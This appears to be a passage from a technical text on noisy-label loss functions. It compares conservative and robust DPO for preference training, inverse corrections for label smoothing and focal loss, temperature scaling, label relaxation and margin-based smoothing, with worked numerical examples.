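Noisy labels also matter when training language models on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats this as a two-class problem. Let h be the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability since DPO training began, minus the same increase for the rejected answer. The model's predicted probability that the annotator's choice is right is σ(t), where t = κh and κ is a positive constant. The loss is cross-entropy, −log σ(t).

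Annotators sometimes pick the wrong answer, or the choice is close to arbitrary. If they flip a fraction ρ of the preferences, two modified losses are available:

conservative: (1 − ρ) · [−log σ(t)] + ρ · [−log σ(−t)]

robust: {(1 − ρ) · [−log σ(t)] − ρ · [−log σ(−t)]} / (1 − 2ρ)

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing with ε = 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that a preference label is flipped. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the robust version, which is negative smoothing with ε = −2ρ/(1 − 2ρ). This version removes the bias caused by the flips. To see why, let L be the loss for the correct preference and L′ the loss for the reverse. When the robust loss is averaged over the flips, the coefficient of L is [(1 − ρ)² − ρ²]/(1 − 2ρ) = 1, and the two terms in L′ cancel.

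With ρ = 0.1 and a true preference probability of 0.8, the ordinary DPO loss on noisy labels is minimised at a predicted probability of 0.74, the conservative DPO loss at 0.69 and the robust DPO loss at 0.8. Conservative DPO therefore moves the prediction further from the true probability than ordinary DPO does.

Robust DPO removes the bias, but it keeps raising t on every example, however confident the model is. The upward push on t from one example is σ(−t) for DPO, σ(−t) − ρ for conservative DPO and σ(−t) + ρ/(1 − 2ρ) for robust DPO. At ρ = 0.1, the conservative push reaches zero at t = 2.2, where the prediction is 0.9, while the robust push never falls below 0.125. On flipped pairs, the robust push is in the wrong direction, though Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the correct pairs outweigh the flipped ones on average. Their error bound implies that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)²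 times as much data as DPO on clean preferences, which is 1.6 times at ρ = 0.1 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4.

In Chowdhury and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with the preference labels flipped in 40% of them. After 1,000 training steps, the average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean data. The test suits the robust loss, because they kept only pairs with a clear winner and flipped them at a known, uniform rate. Conservative DPO with ρ = 0.4 would have its minimum at a probability of 0.52 for the better answer, which would leave the model little to learn. Yet the same smoothing helped when they used it to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning. The average score was then 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing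 and 0.94 with the robust loss.

They also used real preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, where the flip rate is unknown. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with conservative DPO and 51.2% with robust DPO. They chose ρ = 0.1 because it worked best for the robust loss and used the same value for the conservative loss, which might have done better with its own setting. Win rates depend on the answers a model writes and do not measure whether its predicted preference probabilities are right.

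### Inverting label smoothing

If the training labels are clean and the only bias comes from smoothing, solving q = (1 − ε)p + εu for p gives

p(k) = [q(k) − ε/K] / (1 − ε)

For the smudged digit, this turns the smoothed output (0.663, 0.213, 0.123) back into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

The inverse fails when the network has not reached the population minimum. Any output below ε/K becomes negative. With ε = 0.1, the formula turns the overconfident output (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) into (1.003, 0.015, −0.018). Replacing the negative value with 0 and rescaling gives a distribution, but the log loss is then infinite if the digit is a 7. With 1,000 classes and the same ε, every label with a predicted probability below 0.0001 gets a negative value.

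Overfitting causes a less visible failure, because the corrected values are still valid probabilities. If the network has fitted a training example exactly, its output is the smoothed label s, and the inverse returns the one-hot label. The correction has then removed the protection against overconfidence along with the bias. The inverse also multiplies any error in q by 1/(1 − ε). This is harmless at ε = 0.1, but for two-class data with 40% of labels flipped, the same formula with ν in place of ε multiplies errors by five.

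The equations derived earlier for the confidence penalty and the ℓ2 penalty on logits also recover p from the network's output, but they have the same weakness. The confidence-penalty formula fails less often because, with β = 0.1, it gives negative values only for outputs below 0.00005.

### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling cannot undo label smoothing exactly, because smoothing shrinks different logits by different proportions. The table gives the factor that restores the true logit difference for two classes and ε = 0.1.

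| True probability | Smoothed probability | True logit difference | Smoothed logit difference | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.405 | 0.364 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 2.197 | 1.815 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 4.595 | 2.769 | 1.66 |

As the true probability approaches 1, the factor grows without limit, but a compromise value still helps. With a factor of 1.21, the prediction for the last row becomes 0.966, and its excess log loss falls from 0.033 to 0.012.

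Temperature scaling can also offset overfitting, because engineers fit T to validation data. The exact inverse has no free parameter and corrects only the bias in the loss. One could fit its ε to validation data too, but outputs below ε/K would still become negative probabilities. Neither method can restore distinctions the network never learned to make between inputs, which is how Wang, Feng and Zhang explained the poorer results of regularised networks after recalibration.

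### Focal loss and its inverse

The focal loss is a parallel case, because its minimum is also not at p, and a formula recovers p from it. At one input the expected loss is −Σₖ p(k) · (1 − q(k))^γ · log q(k). At the minimum, its derivative with respect to q(k) has the same value for every label, as in the earlier derivations. This makes p(k) · φ(q(k))/q(k) the same for every label, where

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ · (1 − v)^(γ−1) · v · log v

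Dividing each q(k) by φ(q(k)) and rescaling the results to sum to 1 therefore recovers p. For the smudged digit with γ = 1, the minimiser (0.60, 0.26, 0.14) gives the quotients 0.849, 0.238 and 0.123, which rescale to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) up to rounding. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived this transformation and proved that it preserves the most probable label. Because φ is positive between 0 and 1, the transformation never gives negative probabilities, unlike the inverse for label smoothing.

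They tested the transformation on an artificial problem with one input variable, three classes and known true probabilities p. A small network trained with cross-entropy estimated p well, while networks trained with the focal loss at γ = 1 and γ = 5 were underconfident. Temperature scaling brought their estimates closer to p but left a large gap. The transformation reduced both the ECE and the KL divergence from p almost to zero.

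Charoenphakdee and colleagues got mixed results on real images when they trained residual networks with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a larger set of photographed house numbers. The transformation greatly improved the ECE on SVHN, but made it worse for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. It became less effective as networks got larger and data scarcer, while the value of γ with the lowest ECE increased. On CIFAR-10, that value was 0 for 8 layers, 1 for 20 and 2 for 110, and 3 for 110 layers with only a tenth of the data.

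This pattern suggests that the focal loss's underconfidence was cancelling the overconfidence from overfitting, and that correcting exactly for the loss brings the overconfidence back. Consistent with this, the transformation did help on CIFAR-10 when the networks were also trained with label smoothing, which had already reduced the overconfidence. On 30 other data sets, the focal loss usually had a worse ECE than cross-entropy, and the transformation made the two comparable.

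### Limiting the penalty

Another approach is to weaken the penalty where it does most damage, so that less needs correcting. Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed label relaxation in 2021. Instead of one smoothed target, it accepts any distribution that gives the observed label a probability of at least 1 − α. The loss is zero for such a prediction, and otherwise it is the KL divergence from the closest acceptable distribution:

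(1 − α) · log [(1 − α)/q(y)] + α · log [α/(1 − q(y))]

This depends only on q(y), so training does not push the wrong labels towards equal probabilities. If an image of a 4 resembles a 9, the network can keep giving 9 more probability than 7. Training also does not penalise the network for being very confident in a correct label.

With two classes, however, relaxation removes the bias only for labels that are certain. When the predicted probability is between α and 1 − α, the relaxation loss equals the smoothed loss apart from a constant, and for any uncertain label the expected loss is lowest within that range. At α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 therefore still leads to a prediction of 0.82, the same as under smoothing that moves 0.1 to the other label.

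Margin-based label smoothing, which Bingyuan Liu and co-workers introduced in 2022, instead penalises only large gaps between logits. It adds to cross-entropy

λ · Σₖ max(0, z(top) − z(k) − m)

where z(top) is the largest logit and m is the margin. Since a logit gap is the logarithm of a probability ratio, p remains the minimiser whenever the most probable label is at most eᵐ times as likely as any other. With m = 6 this ratio is 403, and the smudged digit's largest ratio is only 7. If a label is certain, the penalty stops the gap at m as long as λ is large enough. With two classes, m = 6 and λ = 0.1, the label gets a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.95 under label smoothing with ε = 0.1. A larger margin reduces the bias further, but it also allows more overconfidence when the network memorises its training labels.
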